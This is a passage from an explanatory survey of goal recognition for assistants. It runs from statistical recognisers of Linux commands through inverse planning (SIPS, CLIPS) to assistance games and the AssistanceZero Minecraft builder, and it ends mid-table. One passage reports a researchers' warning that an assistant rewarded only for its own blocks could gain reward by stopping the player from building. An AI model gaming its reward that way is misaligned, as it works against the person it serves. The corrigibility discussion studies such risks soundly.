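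This smoothing lets a goal's probability recover after a slip. Suppose the user then types `du`, which reports disk use. Suppose also that neither set of sessions contains `du` directly after `mv`. If `du` makes up a quarter of all commands in the checking sessions and 1 in 400 in the moving sessions, the probability that she is checking space rises from 2% to 71%.

After each command, the recogniser ranks the goals and names the top one if its probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 60%, it would name no goal after `ls`, wrongly name checking space after `cd`, and correctly name moving files after `mv`. It can also name the top two or three goals if the sum of their probabilities exceeds the threshold.

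### How often it was right

Blaylock tested the recogniser on five sessions at a time, after training it on the other 452. He ran the same model on the Monroe corpus, 5,000 computer-generated sessions about emergencies in Monroe County, New York, with goals such as clearing a road or setting up a shelter. He trained on 4,500 of these sessions and tested on the other 500. When the recogniser predicts three goals, the prediction counts as correct if the true goal is among them.

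| | Linux, one goal | Linux, three goals | Monroe, one goal | Monroe, three goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 37.6% | 73.7% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| Actions followed by a right prediction | 22.9% | 41.4% | 55.2% | 69.6% |
| Sessions that ended with a right prediction | 37.4% | 59.7% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Average point of settling on the right goal | 3.5 of 5.9 actions | 4.1 of 7.2 | 5.4 of 10.2 | 4.1 of 10.2 |

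The most common Linux goals each had a 9.1% chance of being assigned, so always guessing one of them would be right about 9% of the time. The recogniser's single guesses were right 38% of the time, about four times as often. Even if every user wanted help with her true goal, help based on these guesses would fall well short of the 67% threshold in the Lumière example.

When the recogniser settled on the right single goal, it also did so late, with only about two and a half commands left in the session on average. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because many sessions began with `pwd`, which only displays the current directory, and a user who wants to move files may not reveal whether she is moving or copying them until her last command. Blaylock and Allen say in *Recognizing Instantiated Goals using Statistical Methods* that they chose the thresholds by trying several and keeping the best,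 which probably makes the results look a little better than they should.

An assistant also needs to know which file the user wants to move. Blaylock and Allen used a second model that learns where such details usually appear in a command. The first name after `mv`, for example, is often the file in the goal. This lets the model fill in file names that never occurred in training. Given the true type of goal, it guessed correctly 84% of the time, or 91% with a stricter threshold. But in 18% of cases the detail never appeared in any command, so the model could not find it. With both models combined, 36% of single predictions were right, and these included only about half of the details.

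### Why the Linux users were harder to read

Blaylock generated the Monroe sessions by modifying a planning program to pick at random among the valid plans for a goal. The simulated people make a complete plan and carry it out, and every action succeeds. Monroe also has ten times as much training data, about half as many goals and longer sessions. Because the Monroe and Linux data differ in all these ways, comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap comes from human error. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) gives clearer evidence that errors matter. It tested three newer recognisers on data from Monroe and the game Minecraft, and all three did worse when actions were missing or had the wrong details.

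Some of the Linux errors were typos that happened to produce another valid command, such as `ln` for `ls`. False beliefs harmed the predictions more. One volunteer tried several times to find a file by name with `grep`, which searches for text inside files, when he probably wanted `find`. Blaylock and Allen report in *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition* that such mistakes often ruined the predictions for an entire session. If many volunteers had made this mistake, the counts would have linked `grep` to finding files, making the command useful evidence of that goal. But the corpus has only about 150 commands per goal, and 43 types of command can form 1,849 ordered pairs, so most unusual behaviour appears too rarely for the model to learn it.

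In *Goal Recognition with Variable-Order Markov Models*, Armentano and Amandi propose a model that can vary how many earlier commands it uses. Such a model could distinguish a user's first `ls` from one that follows a long search, but longer sequences are even rarer, so the need for data remains.

Other errors came from the choice of goals. Finding a file by its name and finding one by its ending take nearly the same commands, and the recogniser often confused them. This is partly why allowing it two guesses instead of one raised the share of correct predictions from 38% to 64%. Some goals also include others. A user who wants to move files must first find them, and the recogniser often predicted that finding them was the whole task. Blaylock and Allen's later recogniser, described in *Fast Hierarchical Goal Schema Recognition*, predicts goals at several levels at once.

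Cleaning the data also removed useful evidence. Blaylock dropped command options, although `ls -l` shows file sizes and plain `ls` does not. He discarded many commands that had produced errors, whereas Lumière's designers had treated signs of trouble as evidence that a user needed help. He also left out the failed sessions, about one in six, and with them many of the people an assistant would most need to understand. He left for future work the problem of recognising goals that users fail to reach.

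### Adapting a recogniser to one person

The Linux counts pool everyone's behaviour, but people have different habits. One user may type `date` every few minutes for no reason connected with her task, and another may do so with `pwd`. Lesh (1997), in *Adaptive Goal Recognition*, presents a program called Adapt that tunes an existing recogniser to one person, using records of her recent actions that don't need to be labelled with her goals.

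Adapt treats an inferred goal as a prediction of what the user will do. It replays a recorded session one action at a time until the recogniser identifies a goal. If the recogniser infers after six commands that a user wants to compress all her large files, Adapt checks whether she went on to compress them. It estimates from many sessions how often the recogniser identifies a goal and how often that goal is right. It then tries adding or removing one adjustment at a time, keeps the change that improves the score most, and repeats until no single change helps.

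Lesh tested Adapt on a recogniser called BOCE, which uses logic instead of probabilities. BOCE rules out any goal that an observed action could not serve, so one habitual but irrelevant action can eliminate the true goal. To prevent this, BOCE ignores actions that serve any goal on a list of "background goals". But an action that is a habit on one occasion may be real evidence on another, so each goal added to the list may also make BOCE ignore useful evidence. If the list included every possible background goal, BOCE would never identify a goal.

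Lesh reports that Adapt improved performance by a factor of two to three in two simulated domains. In the first, an artificial cook made omelettes and washed dishes, and Lesh inserted irrelevant actions such as putting butter in a pan. When these made up 29% of the cook's actions, the unadapted recogniser identified about 20% of the goals correctly and about 40% wrongly. After training on 100 sessions, the adapted one identified 80% correctly and made no wrong guesses. The cook stopped work whenever BOCE identified its goal, as if an assistant had finished the task, and the average number of actions per goal fell from 21.4 to about 9. Adaptation helped much less when only 5% of actions were irrelevant, with the average falling from 7.5 to 7.2.

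In the second domain, simulated people searched for an object with certain properties, such as an idle computer with plenty of memory. Adapt learned which properties each person tended to care about. With 60 or 100 training examples, it saved twice as much work as any unadapted version that made a similar number of errors.

Adapt works less well when people abandon their goals. If someone wants to compress her files but stops halfway, a correct guess looks like a mistake. Lesh tested this by cutting some of the cook's training sessions in half. The adapted recogniser identified 82% of goals with no abandoned sessions, 74% when the cook abandoned 15% of its sessions, and 63% when it abandoned 20%, although BOCE still never identified a wrong goal. Lesh used 400 training sessions because 100 had given poor results, and he concedes that collecting so many may be impractical in some domains.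 He also gave Adapt records already divided into separate tasks, unlike a real user's command history.

### Outside the experiment

The Linux volunteers read their goal on the screen and worked on it until they finished or gave up, while people at work choose their own goals, change them and pursue several at once. The prior probabilities also depend on how often the researchers decided to assign each task. A company using the recogniser would have to find out how often its own staff want to move files or check disk space.

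The fixed list of goals causes errors that more data cannot correct. The probabilities of the 19 goals always add up to 100%, so a user who wants something else, such as changing who can read a file, will still appear to want one of the 19. The threshold catches this error only if no listed goal looks likely. Later systems avoid the list by having a language model describe the goal in free text.

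The counts also apply only to these commands. If a new version of Linux added a better search command, the recogniser would give it the same tiny probability under every goal, so using it would provide no evidence. For a spreadsheet or an email program, a developer would have to collect a new set of labelled sessions. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems* describes an alternative in which a planning program works out how a person could reach each goal and compares these plans with what she does. This requires a description of what each action does, but no records of past users.

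## Inferring goals from plans that backtrack or fail

Inverse planning is the alternative to counting past users' commands. It infers a person's goal by finding which goal would have led a planner to the observed actions. A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. The method works only as well as the planner imitates the person, and people overlook things, turn back, and sometimes make their own goal impossible to reach.

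### How people read goals from movement

Inverse planning is also a theory of how people understand each other. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the posterior from a noisy-rational model that penalises a straight step by 1 and a diagonal step by √2.

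Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even if its latest steps pointed equally towards both. An alien heading for B would have saved time by going through the gap. When the wall had no gap, the same path fitted A and B about equally well, and participants rated them about equally likely.

Sometimes the dot walked around the wall and then turned towards B. Participants switched to B at once, but a model with one fixed goal still favoured A, because it could explain the long way round only as noise. Baker and colleagues also tried a model in which the goal can change, a model in which the alien can make a stop on the way, and a simple rule based only on the dot's last movement. In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, 23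 people saw one or more of an alien's routes and predicted its next one. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model of the alien | Goal now | Goal at an earlier moment | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
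| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-movement rule does nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because all the models make similar predictions on most paths. The evidence that people consider the whole route comes mainly from the mazes with a gap. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so the experiments show how people interpret behaviour, not how often they would be right about a real person's goal.

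A changed goal or a stop on the way can explain why someone who plans well takes a detour, but a person who plans badly may take one while wanting the same thing throughout.

### Comparing the cost of two plans

The noisy-rational rule needs the value of every action in every state, for every goal. A program can calculate these for a maze of 17 by 9 squares but not for most larger problems. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to use an ordinary planner instead, running it twice for each goal. The first run finds the cheapest plan for goal G that contains the observed actions O in the right order. The second finds the cheapest plan for G that does not. If c stands for the cost of a plan, then:

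Δ = c(G, with O) − c(G, without O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

This is a noisy-rational choice between a plan that fits the observations and one that does not. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of each goal, as before.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with a walker who takes an indirect route on a grid, again with costs of 1 and √2 per step. After six steps, the lowest-cost plan for reaching goal A that fits those steps costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2. The lowest-cost plan that does not fit them costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. The difference is 3.2 for A but only 0.8 for goal C. With β = 1, the walker's steps have probability 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C. If A and C were the only goals and equally likely at the start, C would now have a posterior probability of 88%. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method kept only goals for which the observed steps lay on a lowest-cost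 plan. It would have rejected every goal on the grid, because the walker's route was not the shortest way to any of them.

Comparing with the best plan that avoids the observed actions also raises the posterior of goals that make those actions necessary. Suppose a walker who cannot move diagonally takes one step up, and the possible goals lie up and to the left, straight up, and up and to the right. The step is on a shortest route to all three, but the goal straight up gets the highest posterior because the other two could be reached just as quickly by starting with a step sideways.

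The method compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans are equally good. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the method gives the observations a probability of 50%, although a person choosing evenly among the four would produce them only 25% of the time.

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on computer-generated plans in six kinds of problem. With an exact planner and half the actions visible, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first. But in Block Words, where someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but with half the actions visible it put the true word at the top in only 54% of problems.

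### A puzzle that players can ruin

Both runs of the planner assume that the person can still reach the goal. For their 2020 paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed a puzzle in which that assumption may be false. A player walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once.

In one example, the player wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. She should first collect two keys at the bottom of the maze. Instead she walks past them and spends her only key on the first door, which brings her closer to the gem but leaves her stuck. An observer would still have little doubt that she wanted the blue gem.

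Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a version of Ramírez and Geffner's method on this example. Once the player was stuck, no plan led to any gem, so the method went back to giving all three equal probability, even though it had already ruled out the red one. In a second example, the player's mistake left only the yellow gem within reach, and the method inferred that she wanted the yellow gem. An assistant using this method would infer from the player's failure to get a gem that she had never wanted it.

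### A player who plans a little at a time

The researchers' solution was to model how the player plans. Their simulated player searches ahead until it has considered a limited number of states, then carries out the partial plan it has found. It searches again from its current state when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The limit on each search is random. In the main experiments it averaged 38 states, and very long searches were rare. During a search, the player prefers states that seem to lie on a short route to her goal g. She examines state s next with probability:

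P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

Here f(s, g) is the number of steps needed to reach s plus an estimate of the distance from s to the goal. The noise parameter γ controls how often she examines a less promising state. At 0.1, the value the researchers used, she nearly always examines the most promising one.

The model produces realistic mistakes without being given a list of typical errors, because its estimate of the remaining distance ignores locked doors. Opening the first door brings the player nearer to the blue gem, so it looks like progress. A long search would reveal that she cannot open the next door, but a short search ends before that, and she uses up her key.

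Once the player has a plan, she follows it exactly. In noisy-rational choice, by contrast, the person knows the best action at every step but sometimes fails to take it.

### Tracking goals and plans together

The program observes the player's moves but not her plans. It can't check every combination of goal and plan that could explain those moves, because there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), therefore uses a particle filter, which approximates the posterior with a limited set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan, such as getting the blue gem and walking to the first door to open it.

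The program starts by drawing particles from the prior, with 10 for each possible goal in the accuracy tests. After each of the player's moves, it does the following:

- If a particle's plan has run out, it extends the plan by running the limited search.
- It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of what it observed, given where that particle's plan would have put the player. A small allowance for observation error means that a slight mismatch does not eliminate a particle.
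- If a few particles have acquired most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones.

The posterior probability that a gem is the player's goal is the total weight of the particles that have that gem as their goal. The program saves time because it never plans much further ahead than the player has walked.

Dropping light particles can remove a goal that later turns out to be right, so the full algorithm includes a step called rejuvenation. This step sometimes either gives a particle a new goal near the player's current position or replans from about where the particle's plan and the player's path separated. The algorithm uses a standard acceptance test to decide whether to keep each change, so that the changes do not distort the posterior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that SIPS needs rejuvenation to interpret failed plans, but that the step is hard to tune and can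 slow the program down.

### Why action noise misreads backtracking

In another example, the player needs two keys for the blue gem. She picks up one, walks past the other, opens a door, and then turns back for the key she missed. Until she turns back, her moves suggest that she wants the yellow gem. SIPS then switches to the blue gem, as human observers do, while a noisy-rational baseline still gives the yellow gem a high probability.

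This happens because a noisy-rational player may undo her own steps at any time. The baseline in this comparison used β = 5 and a discount factor of 0.9. If a gem is worth 1 and the player is ten steps away, a step towards it is worth about 0.39 and a step away from it about 0.31. If these are her only two options, she will step away from the gem she wants about 41% of the time, so stepping away from a gem is only weak evidence that she wants something else.

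Some of this comes from the settings. If each step carried a penalty of 1, with no discounting, a player with β = 1 would step the wrong way only 12% of the time. But these settings cause a different problem. Suppose the player who wants the blue gem walks six steps past the second key before she turns back. Under the noisy-rational rule, each of those steps is a separate slip that multiplies the odds of the yellow gem by 7.4, so the odds reach about 160,000 to 1. Each step back divides them by 7.4, so they become even only when she has retraced all six. A lower β would keep the odds from rising as high, but they would still take six steps to recover.

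A model of limited planning can explain all six steps as the result of a single short search. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of players who want the blue gem make this mistake, and that everyone who wants the yellow gem walks the same six steps. After six steps, the odds are only 5 to 1 in favour of the yellow gem. If players who want the blue gem then turn back with probability 0.5, and those who want the yellow gem with probability 0.01, a single step back changes the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the blue gem.

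The version of Ramírez and Geffner's method also recovered slowly on this path. It penalises a goal for the full extra length of the route, and the player's detour had made every remaining route to the blue gem much longer than the best one.

### How well SIPS worked

To test whether SIPS interprets behaviour as people do, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed volunteers ten paths through the puzzle, six of which included a detour or a failure. Every six steps, the volunteers rated how likely each of the three gems was to be the goal. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with those from SIPS and at 0.51 with those from the noisy-rational baseline. There were only eight volunteers according to the main text, or five according to the supplement. The researchers also designed the paths to include notable mistakes, so the difference between the two correlations would probably be smaller for ordinary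 play.

They measured accuracy on computer-generated behaviour in four tasks: the gem puzzle, Block Words, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, and attacking a set of servers. One version of the baseline calculated values without information about which states would matter. Another was given the test paths in advance and calculated values only for the states on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three-quarters of a path.

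| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gem puzzle | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Server attack | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the gem puzzle and the server attack, the ordinary baseline did no better than chance. These tasks have so many states that its calculation did not finish properly, so its scores are evidence about how much computation it needs, not about how people behave. In the taxi task, which has only 125 states, the baseline clearly beat SIPS late in the path.

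No real assistant could know in advance what a user will do, but this baseline tests the noisy-rational rule when computing power is not a constraint. By the three-quarter point it beat SIPS in all four tasks, but SIPS was ahead earlier in three of them. After a quarter of the path in the gem puzzle, for example, SIPS was right 74% of the time and the baseline 44%. Early guesses are useful because the assistant can still save the user some work.

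The version of Ramírez and Geffner's method was generally the most accurate. In Block Words and the server attack, it was right every time by the three-quarter point. But it was much slower, taking more than five minutes per step in the server attack, where SIPS took about half a minute or less.

SIPS was meant to handle failed plans, but these scores barely measure how well it does so. In most of the tasks, a player cannot get stuck, and the researchers ran the accuracy tests without rejuvenation. They also generated the imperfect paths with the same planning model that SIPS uses, which gave it an advantage.

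Five people then played the gem puzzle and Block Words, with 15 problems in each. After three-quarters of a path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem puzzle and 73% in Block Words, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the method can infer real players' goals, although only a few people took part. The supplement suggests that the researchers recorded only attempts that reached the goal, so the figures may leave out players who got stuck.

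SIPS also depends on an assumption about how people estimate their distance from a goal. The researchers simulated Block Words players who had a good sense of how much work remained. SIPS was right 77% of the time when it assumed this, but only 33% of the time when it assumed that players only counted the unfinished parts of the word. A developer who replaces β with a model of planning therefore also has to get assumptions like this one right. The model also assumes that the player knows the puzzle's true rules. It can represent someone who doesn't look far enough ahead, but it can't easily represent a spreadsheet user who firmly and wrongly believes that the Sort command is in the Insert menu.

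### Proposing goals as the evidence comes in

SIPS starts with a short list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extended it to a version of Block Words in which the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, 145 to 807 words were possible. Planning for every word would be slow, and people clearly don't do it.

The extended algorithm completes partial words using statistics about which letters follow each other. If someone puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, it may propose "pink". It then checks the proposal by inverse planning. If the person next puts *t* on top of the *p*, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would need that *p* and would not cover it. The algorithm also divides each new particle's weight by the probability of proposing it. Without this correction, words that the letter statistics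 make likely to be proposed would receive too much weight.

The researchers compared this model's guesses with those of 100 people. On a measure of overlap where 1 means identical, the model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the number of particles. Checking every possible word scored 0.31, and completing words without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. The differences are small, and all three methods were far from reproducing people's guesses. The model was more distinctive in making some of the same mistakes as people. In a scenario with a misleading start, both kept favouring "atom" and "custom" after the evidence for them had weakened. The model matched people best with only two particles, which suggests that people consider very few possibilities at a time.

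This model also brings back action noise, so it includes both limited planning and random slips. The simulated person still searches only a limited distance, but then chooses each step by the noisy-rational rule, using the values the search estimated.

### Adding what the person says

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) applies inverse planning to situations described in words, using a planner to work out costs and the noisy-rational rule to model actions. People who want help usually say something, and *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's words as a second source of evidence about her goal. Its system, CLIPS, plays a version of the gem puzzle in which a robot helps the player.

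Suppose the player asks for "the red key" when the maze contains three. CLIPS assumes that she has planned for both herself and the robot, and that her request describes part of this joint plan. For each gem, it works out a joint plan and picks out a few important actions, such as handing over a particular key. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to describe those actions in the words she used. In simplified form:

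P(g | moves, words) ∝ P(g) × P(moves | plan for g) × P(words | plan for g)

If a player asks for a red key while walking towards the yellow gem, and only one of the red keys would help her get there, she most likely means that one. CLIPS can also fill in what a player leaves out. When a player asked for one red key but needed two, it fetched both.

The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. In one puzzle, the player asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so the robot can safely open that door without knowing which gem she wants.

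CLIPS updates its beliefs using only the player's moves and words. A robot that also treated its own behaviour as part of the player's plan could infer, from not having moved yet, that she had chosen a goal for which she needed no help. The hidden experts in the Lumière studies made a similar mistake when they took a user's response to their advice as evidence that they were right.

The researchers tested it on 30 puzzles with four gems and on 25 simulated household tasks, such as setting a table. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal.

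| Evidence | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Guessing would give the true goal in the gem puzzles a probability of 0.25, so the player's moves were almost useless without her words. The researchers had chosen many of the puzzles because the words were ambiguous without the moves, or the moves without the words, and the relative value of the two could be quite different in everyday software. They also asked 100 people to judge the gem puzzles. On average, these people gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, and their ratings correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29 when it received the rules, the instruction and a picture of the final position. GPT-4V is an early model of this kind, so its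 result is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

In the gem puzzles, the methods compared with CLIPS needed plans 26% to 68% longer to reach the player's goal. However, the player was simulated and generally followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes. Real players may be less cooperative and less consistent. CLIPS also has to consider every goal on its list, which would take too long if there were many, and it cannot ask the player which key she means.

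## A Minecraft assistant that works out what the player is building

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that helps real people build houses in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. The player can see a plan of the house but the program cannot, so it works out the plan from the player's actions. It adds and removes blocks while the player is still building.

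### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. At each step the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant takes an action aᴿ. Both then receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state and θ stands for what the person wants, such as the plan of a house. Together they try to maximise

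E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over everything uncertain, including the possible values of θ.

One of the idea's two main sources is *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which describes an assistant that can see a user's actions but not her goal. Fern and colleagues published a first version in 2007, and Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process, after the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards. The assistant updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule. It first predicts the user's actions with the noisy-rational rule, then corrects the predictions by counting what she does. Suppose the rule predicts that she will open a certain folder 80% of the time, and the designer gives this prediction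 the weight of ten observations. If she then opens a different folder ten times in a row, the predicted chance falls to 8 in 20, or 40%.

Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the assistant's surroundings. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat her as a second player who can adapt to the assistant, which gives her a reason to teach it. In one example, a person makes two items by hand, choosing between paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

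Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this would conclude that she preferred paperclips, perhaps strongly, and would make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or 47.8. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She does better by choosing an action that would be slightly worse if she were alone, which the noisy-rational rule would treat as a slip.

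### Why an unsure assistant waits

Fern and colleagues' assistant can choose its action by averaging over goals, as CLIPS does. For each action a, it calculates

H(a) = [sum over goals g of P(g | observations) × Q(s, a, g)]

where Q(s, a, g) is the value of the action if the person's goal is g. Suppose that a correct block is worth 1, a wrong block −1 and doing nothing 0. By the same reasoning as Horvitz's threshold for offering help, the assistant should place a block only if it is more than 50% sure of it. When many goals are still likely, few blocks pass this test, and the assistant does nothing.

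This average leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a block is right and cannot remove it later. Placing it now is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If the player's next move will show whether the block is right, waiting is worth 0.6, because the assistant will place the block only if it is. In Minecraft the assistant can remove a wrong block, which makes waiting less valuable, but the mistake still wastes time. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a simpler block-building task, where a helper that is slow to infer the goal has little left to do, and one that commits too early may have to undo its work.

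Fern and colleagues tested their assistant with 12 graduate students in several tasks. In one, the user had to fetch wood, food or gold from a grid of 49 squares and open a door to enter each square. The assistant could open a door after each of the user's moves. It reduced the number of actions by more than half, while opening doors at random reduced it by 25% and an assistant that knew the goal reduced it by 78%. Waiting was never better than opening a door in this task, because opening the wrong door was no worse than doing nothing. In simulations of the same task, searching three moves ahead increased the reduction from 54% to 62%, but the assistant took 2.6 seconds to choose each action instead of 0.03.

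Averaging over goals can also protect a goal that the assistant thinks less likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared a robot that averaged in the gem puzzles with one that pursued a single goal picked at random from the posterior. The random robot sometimes made another likely goal impossible to reach, whereas the averaging robot kept both within reach. However, a robot that averages acts confidently even when its posterior is wrong. In the one gem puzzle where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, the averaging robot failed, while the random robot sometimes helped.

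### When a player corrects the assistant

In an assistance game, a correction is more evidence about θ. Suppose the assistant has built a wall five blocks high and is 80% sure that the player wants five blocks rather than four. The player then breaks a block in the top row. If players do this with probability 0.5 when they want four blocks and 0.02 when they want five, the probability of five falls to 14%. Breaking another block in that row now has an expected reward of 0.86 − 0.14, or 0.72, so the assistant should remove the rest of the row. It has no reason to resist the correction, because its reward depends on the house the player wants.

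This works only if the assistant's model of the player gives the correction enough weight. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which it does not. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%.

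The person puts her block at the side. A noisy-rational robot expects this move half the time from someone who wants the other shape, because that person could equally well start at the side or on top. The move can therefore at most double the odds of the correct shape, however rational the robot assumes the person is. The probability of the correct shape rises to 33%, and the robot puts its block on top. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape either way.

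Lazarski and Fisac have the robot assume that the person anticipates how a robot would interpret her move. Someone who wants one block in each place would then start on top, because a robot is more certain to respond correctly to that move. The robot therefore takes a side block as a sign that she wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for a perfectly rational person in this example, the robot's posterior probability for the correct shape rises to 100%. They tested the method only by calculation. A real player who wants one block in each place but starts at the side out of habit would get the wrong shape from this robot.

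### The building game

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a larger set that, like human preferences, had some structure. Their game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The goals are houses that volunteers built in Minecraft, some shrunk to fit. The grid allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ different structures, so no program could calculate a posterior by checking each one.

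At each step, the player and the assistant can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. They have unlimited blocks but can only reach those nearby. The reward is the reduction in the number of blocks left to place or break to complete the house. Some help, such as digging out the foundation once the player has marked its outline, requires little knowledge of the plan, while placing decorations requires much more. The researchers tested the assistant on houses that were not used for training.

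### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. PPO can train an agent to build a house when the agent is given the plan. With the plan hidden, the first assistant built 0% of the house on average and saved the simulated player no actions.

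The assistant had to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from a single, very noisy reward, which also depended on what the player did. Even sensible guesses about the next block were sometimes wrong, and early in training most guesses were wrong. The clearest pattern in the reward was that placing and breaking blocks lowered it, so the assistant learned to do very little of either.

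The researchers improved PPO by removing the network's memory, rewarding only the assistant's own blocks and adding a separate training signal for choosing the right type of block. The best version built 7% of the house. But the researchers warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks could earn more reward by preventing the player from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

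### Predicting first, then planning

Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess better than any human by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The rules of chess determine what position each move leads to and who has won at the end. The Minecraft assistant's network has to predict what the player will do next and which blocks will earn a reward, because the game's rules don't determine either.

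The network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs: a suggested action for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house, and a probability for each action the player might take next. The search then repeats these steps:

- Choose an action for the assistant, favouring those that have done well in the search so far, those the network suggests and those the search has seldom tried.
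- Draw an action for the player from the network's predictions.
- Work out the resulting state, and estimate the reward from the predicted house.
- Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not yet examined. Estimate the future reward from there, and use it to update the values of the actions that led there.

The search runs 100 of these simulations per action during training and 20 when playing with people. In each simulation, it scores the assistant's blocks with the predictions from before the player's move and the player's blocks with the predictions from after it, because the player's choice of block, unlike the assistant's own, is evidence about the house. CLIPS avoids learning from its own behaviour for the same reason.

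AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the blocks in the player's intended house, rather than applying Bayes' rule to a list of possible houses. During training, the researchers know the true house and adjust the network to give the true blocks a higher probability. With enough training, its predictions should come close to the posterior. The network makes a separate prediction for each location, which loses some information about how the blocks are related. If a wall is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the network can predict only a 50% chance of brick at each location, not that all the blocks will match. Once the player places one block, though, it can update its predictions for the whole wall.

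With the same simulated player as in the PPO tests, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The player placed or broke blocks 158 times, down from 200 when building alone, and together they completed 80% of the house, up from 71%. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the search helped by producing better examples for the network to learn from. In a separate test, an assistant without memory made no useful contribution.

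### Which model of the player to train with

AssistanceZero needs a simulated player to practise with, and the assistant can learn to interpret only the behaviour that this player shows. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version received a bonus for randomness, so it approximates noisy-rational choice. Three learned to imitate recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced human assistant helped. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with planning.

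The researchers used cross-entropy to measure how well each model predicted real players' actions. Cross-entropy is the average of −log P(action) over the actions the players took, so lower values mean better predictions. The researchers also measured how quickly each model built houses on its own. The table shows the imitation and piKL models that learned from all 18 sessions.

| Model of the player | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
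|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
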